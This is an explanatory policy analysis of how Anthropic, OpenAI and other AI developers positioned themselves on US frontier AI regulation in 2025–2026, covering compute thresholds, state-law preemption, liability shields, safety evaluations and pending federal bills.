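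Some critics thought Anthropic's conditions amounted in effect to a ban. The full headline of Masnick's (2026) *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* adds that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." One condition is a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model, and Anthropic believes it has helped Chinese developers get to within a few months of American ones. The letter's signers called distillation a widely used and legitimate technique, but accepted that targeted laws could deal with unlawful copying. Anthropic said it wanted the same thing, so the two sides may disagree mostly about how much copying is unlawful.

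The request for a rule against distillation looks most like ordinary commercial self-defense. Distillation lets one company benefit from another's spending on model capabilities, which is a different complaint from free-riding on its safety spending. A rule against distillation would help Anthropic even if every distilled model were harmless.

The timing also looks bad for the closed developers. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says the large American labs have a conflict because they are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot priced the model that October at half the rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An independent benchmark firm scored the two models at 55 and 58, respectively. But Anthropic was asking Congress for regulation in 2023,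 long before Kimi was a threat, so Chinese competition can at most explain why its warnings became more useful to the company.

Those warnings may also have cost Anthropic money. According to a Financial Times count cited in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics accused the company of helping to bring the ban on itself.

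Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including one of OpenAI's, offered the same capability, according to The Next Web. A company that wanted equal rules would object to an order aimed at it alone, but so would a company that supported restrictions only until it had to obey one. In its June proposal, Anthropic had suggested holding equally capable models to the same standards as one possible safeguard against misuse of government power.

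### Who would bear each rule

The wording of AI developers' proposals is better evidence of what they want than arguments about their motives. As in the chemical industry, a company that wants to burden smaller competitors would likely ask for low size thresholds and expensive duties.

Two of the proposals set a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anthropic's threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, starts at ten times that number, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would instead define a covered model by what it can do.

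| Proposal | Who it would cover | Main duties | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Independent evaluation, public risk reports, a security program | Yes, though lawmakers would choose the method |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | The most capable models, with no number given | Federal evaluation before release, annual audits, security for unreleased weights | No |
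| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | Public reports for all; audits for large companies; independent verification for the largest | Only for an imminent catastrophic risk, by temporary order |
| Secure AI Act | Models above a capability threshold | Federal access for testing | No |

Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most small companies, and even some that the FRONTIER Act would cover. For example, a startup might have trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, earned $200 million in revenue and spent $1.5 billion on AI. Under the bill, it would be a "large" developer because it has passed $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over that period. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Anthropic's proposal would exempt it because it earns less than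 $500 million a year and spends only about $500 million a year.

A company just above Anthropic's threshold might still find the rules harder to afford than Anthropic would. If compliance cost every covered developer $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue and 0.2 percent for one with $10 billion. The largest companies would gain some advantage, but over competitors that already had considerable resources.

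The lower compute threshold that Anthropic proposed would cover more of its own models than the FRONTIER Act's threshold would. Using figures the company published in December 2026, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Act would not require reports on those models, although Anthropic would remain a covered developer if any of its models passed the threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold but, according to the summary, not lower it. A company looking for an easy rule would have preferred the bill's threshold to Anthropic's.

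Open-weight developers would have a harder time under Anthropic's version than under OpenAI's. Anthropic would judge a model's risk after accounting for active safeguards. A closed developer can monitor customers and cut off those who misuse its model, but an open-weight developer can't once people have downloaded the weights. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results on the same test. Whether this is fair depends on whether the closed developer's safeguards work. Anthropic says testing should settle the question, and it has worked with another company on training methods that might make open models safer.

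Under OpenAI's version, an open-weight developer could receive a bad evaluation, publish its response and release the model anyway. This would put little burden on OpenAI or its competitors. OpenAI might benefit more from another of its requests, that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not gone through a recognized evaluation. That rule would favor companies with good access to the evaluators.

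### Whether a US rule would reach foreign developers

The strongest open-weight competitor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. On December 3, 2026, it was about three months behind the closed frontier, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, according to Raschka. The research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index, put the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months.

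The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, could cover Moonshot as written. It defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a large enough model. Deploying a model includes making it available in that commerce for others to use, modify or copy (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Moonshot sells access to its models in US dollars and offers the weights for download, so it could meet both definitions.

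Enforcement would be much harder. The bill would allow daily fines of up to $1 million per violation of its reporting and verification rules, and up to $10 million per violation of an emergency order. But a US court may have little to seize from a company whose staff and computers are in China, and an emergency order could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The government could punish American firms that host or use the model, but Amodei argued this would do nothing about dangerous users, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He thought testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to some of it because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

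Anthropic's financial thresholds could exempt Moonshot if it earned less than $500 million a year from AI and spent less than $1 billion on research. Amazon spends far more, so it would be less likely to be exempt. A mandate might therefore bind an American open-weight developer six months behind the frontier but not a Chinese one three months behind. It would be strange for a company that mainly wanted protection from cheap Chinese models to request such a law. A limit on the pace of development would be an even stranger request, since American developers could lose their lead if they slowed down and Moonshot did not.

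That makes testing and security rules a poor way of raising foreign rivals' costs. Anthropic's other requests would do more to raise them. Besides the measures on distillation, it wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. Chip controls mostly hurt Anthropic's foreign competitors, and they would slow Moonshot's training even if its models passed every safety test. Amodei says that the main purpose of the controls is to keep authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority, and that he has held this position for years. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes to respond to Chinese competition by giving American open-weight developers a safe harbor, meaning legal protection if they meet certain conditions. That would help Anthropic's American competitors.

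## Whether AI developers seek relief from state laws, liability and outside rule-writing

OpenAI has sought relief from state AI laws since at least March 2025, and in 2026 it backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. Anthropic opposed that bill and wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a strong federal law. Chemical and electric companies spoke mainly through ACC and NERC, so most of their disagreements stayed hidden. AI developers endorse rival bills in public, so their individual positions are easier to see.

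### OpenAI's offer of March 2025

In early 2025 the White House science office asked the public for ideas for a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) responded by proposing that AI companies voluntarily work with a single federal office and help it understand their models' capabilities and risks. In return, the companies would get liability protections, including freedom from state rules on "frontier model security."

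OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. According to CSIS, the bill contained a "kill switch" provision for shutting down risky models completely, and it would have put duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers. OpenAI also complained about the 781 AI bills already introduced in the states that year, although many covered other subjects, such as deepfakes and bias.

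In an interview published by Insurance Journal, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said part of the incentive for companies should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff."

This is strong evidence that OpenAI wanted to escape state law. But under its offer, companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." ACC had asked for binding federal rules as well as a ceiling on state rules, while OpenAI asked only for the ceiling. The electric industry is a closer precedent, because in 1968 it set up a voluntary system to prevent a law.

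OpenAI also argued that state laws would help China, because states could enforce them more easily against American developers than against Chinese ones. The same is true of a federal law, so the argument also counts against the mandate that OpenAI now supports.

As part of the trade, the government would also share classified intelligence about threats and make it easier for participants to win federal contracts, benefits a company can't buy. Chemical companies came to value the watchlist checks in their security program for a similar reason.

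### Passing state laws in order to replace them

By 2026 OpenAI was supporting state laws, a new plan that Lehane called "reverse federalism." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*, citing Politico, described it as an attempt to pass similar laws in enough states that they would work almost like a national one. OpenAI had eventually endorsed California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It had also lobbied in New York, where the RAISE Act became law that December, and in Illinois, where it endorsed a bill that would require developers to undergo audits. Illinois lawmakers approved an audit requirement in SB 315 in 2026.

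In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposes that Congress turn what the three laws have in common into a national framework, give CAISI a formal role, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. States could still make their own rules on matters such as youth protection and electricity.

ACC did something similar on a smaller scale when it supported New York's lenient law on plant security. A company that backs modest laws in large states gets rules it can accept and gives Congress a modest model to copy. Some supporters of preemption dislike this approach. The groups that signed R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) complained that a few states might set "de facto national standards," roughly the outcome OpenAI hoped for.

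The same groups argued that a patchwork of state laws hurts startups most, because large companies can absorb the cost of following many different rules. That may be true of AI laws in general, but it hardly applies to the laws on frontier models, since SB 53 and the final version of the RAISE Act cover only developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

The existing state laws don't differ much, although a patchwork could in principle be expensive for large developers, which sell the same model in every state. CSIS reports that New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California and Illinois typically allow 15 days but shorten that to 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Of the three, only Illinois requires an outside evaluation. A developer could satisfy all three states by hiring one evaluator and always meeting the shortest deadline.

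OpenAI calls the state laws "harmonized," which makes it harder to argue that they conflict. Preemption would help the company more by blocking future state laws than by resolving conflicts among existing ones. Legislators in New York and California both removed outside evaluations from their bills amid industry opposition, but Illinois then made them compulsory. If other states follow Illinois and add their own requirements, the cost of compliance will keep rising. However, OpenAI endorsed audits in Illinois and asked Congress for them too, so it was not simply trying to keep the weakest requirements in place.

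The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, reviewed each provision of OpenAI's blueprint and found a problem with the timing of preemption. Congress can displace state laws with a single sentence, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify outside assessors. In the meantime, the state laws might be gone and the federal system might not yet work. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place," but a framework could be enacted long before anyone is able to run it.

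### Anthropic's conditions for preemption

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would let Congress preempt state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures Anthropic proposes. Even then, preemption would cover only the tasks that Congress has expressly taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, and no state law would be preempted by implication. This last condition would rule out the kind of argument DHS made in 2006 against stricter state rules for chemical plants.

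Anthropic called for "surgical" preemption, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. This put the company at odds with the White House, as President Trump had urged Congress to pass a law superseding state rules on AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

A company that mainly wanted to escape state laws would be unlikely to set these terms. Anthropic would still get some relief, because a strong federal law would replace state rules on testing. Its position may also be good bargaining, since the threat of further state laws gives Congress a reason to act. By using its own framework as the measure of a strong law, Anthropic also gives itself a say in what the law contains, which is more consistent with wanting to shape the rules than with wanting to avoid them.

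The two companies also split over a Massachusetts bill in the summer of 2026. Axios reported that Anthropic endorsed a version requiring independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings. That version would also have let the state attorney general sue developers that did not comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

Elon Musk's company xAI instead sued on April 9, 2026, to stop Colorado from enforcing its AI Act, a broad law on "high-risk" AI systems. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A federal court blocked the law three days after that, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung 2026). Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement.

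While xAI was fighting a binding Colorado law, it agreed to let CAISI test its models before release, as did Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI had proposed a similar combination of voluntary federal testing and no state mandate in 2025. The comparison is loose because the Colorado law was not mainly about frontier models, and a company can object to one state's law without objecting to all of them.

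Google's and Meta's positions on individual bills are harder to separate from the industry's. CSIS names both, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, among the companies that gave regulators their views on nearly all the major frontier AI rules, but it describes the industry in general as opposing compulsory outside evaluations.

State legislators mostly answered the push for preemption by passing more laws. The New York Senate approved the RAISE Act while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. In California, Senator Scott Wiener introduced the much lighter SB 53 after his earlier bill, SB 1047, was vetoed.

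### Liability for catastrophes

ACC never publicly asked for a limit on damages. OpenAI asked for liability protection in its 2025 offer, and a year later it supported a bill that would have provided a lot of it.

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois's SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, including cases in which a model helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. Developers would have qualified only if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

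SB 3444 would have made victims show intent or recklessness rather than ordinary negligence. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, that this is not a common legal standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a weak requirement. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing it.

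The threshold would also have had the strange result that a developer could expect to pay less for a larger disaster. Suppose victims have a 30 percent chance of winning an ordinary negligence case and a 3 percent chance of proving recklessness. If a disaster causes $900 million in property damage, the shield doesn't apply and the developer's expected cost is $270 million. If the damage is $1.1 billion, the shield applies and the expected cost drops to $33 million.

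OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." That was fair about the general effect but exaggerated, because the shield did not cover reckless or intentional harm.

Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and created a system for reporting incidents. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. A company seeking protection from lawsuits would not normally support a new ground for suing it. However, this part of the bill might have cost OpenAI more than Anthropic, because ChatGPT, which already had over 400 million users in early 2025, is much more widely used by the public than Claude.

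OpenAI's position had changed by June 2026. Its blueprint says that liability rules should preserve accountability for severe harms and "should not provide blanket safe harbors." The word "blanket" leaves room for a narrower protection, which the blueprint doesn't describe. Anthropic's framework is more specific and says that following the federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor, or even a presumption against liability under state law. Those terms would leave a developer about as exposed to liability as a chemical company was under CFATS.

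Both companies did ask for some of the lesser protections that the older industries wanted. Anthropic proposed exempting incident reports from public records laws, much as ACC wanted to keep security plans out of public view. OpenAI asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share threat intelligence and testing methods with each other. It presumably meant antitrust law, which was also the main legal concern in the early bills on grid reliability.

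The wish for liability protection therefore explains part of what OpenAI asked for in 2025 and in Illinois, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic want a federal mandate. OpenAI first asked for the protection without a mandate, and Anthropic has turned the protection down.

### SB 53 beside what developers had already promised

If companies shape a law, it should resemble what they already do. The table follows CSIS in comparing SB 53 with two earlier documents. The first is the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which 20 leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises. The second is a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed in 2025 for legislators to adopt.

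| Kind of duty | Duty | SB 53 | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Adopt a safety framework and make it public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test | Assess each model's dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Act on the results | Take steps to reduce the risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect staff | Shield whistleblowers from retaliation | Yes | No | Yes |
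| Secure | Keep intruders away from models and their weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The signers had already promised most of what the duties to publish and test required. SB 53 went further by requiring developers to report incidents to the state by a deadline. CSIS found this requirement in most of the laws but not consistently in the companies' documents. SB 53 made outside evaluation optional, and developers only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

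Keeping a voluntary safety commitment can cost a company more than making one. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. A legal duty to test would have added little to what those three already did, but it would have required more of the other four. The three therefore also had a reason to want the law, since it would stop competitors from saving money by testing less.

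CSIS found it "surprising" that Anthropic's 2025 proposal left out security for model weights, given how valuable the weights are. The proposal was explicitly about transparency, which may explain the omission. A year later, when losing its models had become much more dangerous, Anthropic proposed the broadest security duty of any developer, going further than OpenAI's proposal.

Outsiders can tell from a company's website whether it has published what it must, but not whether its defenses are sound. Anthropic proposes that developers describe their security to the public in general terms and give a government agency the details on request. DHS went further with high-risk chemical plants, which needed its approval for their security plans. According to CSIS, SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose basic precautions that they choose themselves.

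The law also covered few models at first, because it applies only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded that threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and that about fifteen fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If those estimates were right, Anthropic could support laws like SB 53 while its competitors bore most of the obligations. But the estimates were uncertain, and Anthropic's 2026 proposal would lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover about six times as many models if their developers were large enough.

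### Who would run the tests

Under SB 53, developers write their own safety frameworks, so they already control much of the content. A federal law that requires testing would raise the harder question of who designs the tests and therefore decides what counts as safe.

OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the risks, whereas the administration chose the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI had already worked with CAISI for some time, so its preference resembles the chemical associations' loyalty to CISA. There are also good public reasons to prefer a civilian scientific office, which can publish more of its work than an intelligence agency can.

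Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would have to finish each evaluation by a legal deadline. If it ran out of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 45 days, and the deadline is 60 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI will finish only two evaluations before the deadline, and the other three developers could release their models before CAISI had finished evaluating them. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise wrote that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed.

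Anthropic would start with private evaluators, who would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its best models and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions. To keep developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. It also suggests that evaluators could draw on a common fund instead of depending on one company's fees.

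Anthropic is less definite about how much power officials should have. It offers lawmakers an optional safeguard under which the agency could step in only after certain violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. If both of them thought a model was safe, the agency could not act on its own scientists' disagreement. FERC depends on NERC in a somewhat similar way, because it cannot write reliability standards itself. Anthropic also says the government might eventually take over the evaluators' work.

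Neither company asked for an industry body to write the rules, as NERC did, or said that the government must never control a particular technical decision, as ACC did with inherently safer technology. OpenAI came closer to ACC's position by insisting that developers keep the final decision on whether to release a model.

### No settled code and no equivalent of NERC

Utilities had been writing operating guides for 45 years when their standards became binding in 2007. ACC's Security Code was five years old when the DHS rules took effect. Newsom signed SB 53 only sixteen months after the Seoul commitments. AI developers also have no shared code, since each company writes its own framework and can revise it. When ACC asked Congress for credit for its members' past work, legislators could read the code to see what that work was supposed to include, whereas an AI developer making the same request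 would have to explain its own framework.

Measurements of AI risk are also less mature than those for the grid. NERC could require that the grid survive the loss of its largest line or generator, and engineers could calculate whether it would. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there is no agreed way to measure the risk that people will lose control of an AI system, or how far AI has begun to improve itself. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods for measuring self-improvement with help from the developers. That would give the companies influence over the rules even if they wrote none of the law. This influence would be hard to avoid, because the companies have the models and many of the people who understand them.

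The Frontier Model Forum is the nearest thing to a trade body for safety rules. Its *FMF Response* (2025) describes it as an industry-supported nonprofit, and it uses its member companies' expertise to develop best practices. No law lets it make those practices binding or fine a company that ignores them. A self-regulatory organization on NERC's model would have to be built almost from nothing. The industry also has only about five frontier developers, so if each had one vote, any three could decide what the other two had to do.

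These companies also disagree in ways that ACC's members never did in public. Durbin could give legislators a single answer about what the chemical industry wanted, but legislators in Illinois and Massachusetts heard different answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Competing endorsements may weaken the industry's influence over the rules, since a legislator who wants a strict bill can cite one developer's support against another's objections. The disagreement also means that no single explanation can account for why "the industry" wants regulation.

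### Federal legislation up to December 2026

Supporters of preemption have tried several routes through Congress. The next table lists the main federal proposals since 2025.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a large budget bill | Congress dropped it |
| Late 2025 | A block on state AI laws, in the annual defense bill | Republicans dropped it |
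| March 2026 | White House recommendations for a light federal law | A proposal with no legal force |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft with three years of preemption | Its sponsors introduced the frontier AI part separately |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No House vote by mid-September |
| September 2026 | Senate talks on a stricter bill | No published text by mid-September |

The first two attempts would have limited state laws without putting much in their place. After the second, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said that "both sides are kind of dug in" (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House also said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Jenner & Block, *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*) and advised against creating a new federal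 AI regulator (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026).

The Great American AI Act offered more in exchange for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, which is close to Anthropic's position.

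On July 23 the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. To "prevent a patchwork of state regulations," it would set one national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI had asked for nearly the same thing seven weeks earlier. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

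In the Senate, Thune, Ted Cruz of Texas and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota were negotiating a tougher bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from a Reuters report and said that the negotiators were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

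A bill on those lines would show how much each company values what it has asked for. OpenAI would get relief from state laws but have to accept a federal veto over its releases, which it has opposed. Anthropic would get the veto it asked for but have to decide whether the rest of the law was strong enough to justify giving up the state laws. Neither company had faced that choice by the start of December 2026, because Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. The rules in California, New York and Illinois remained the main American mandates.
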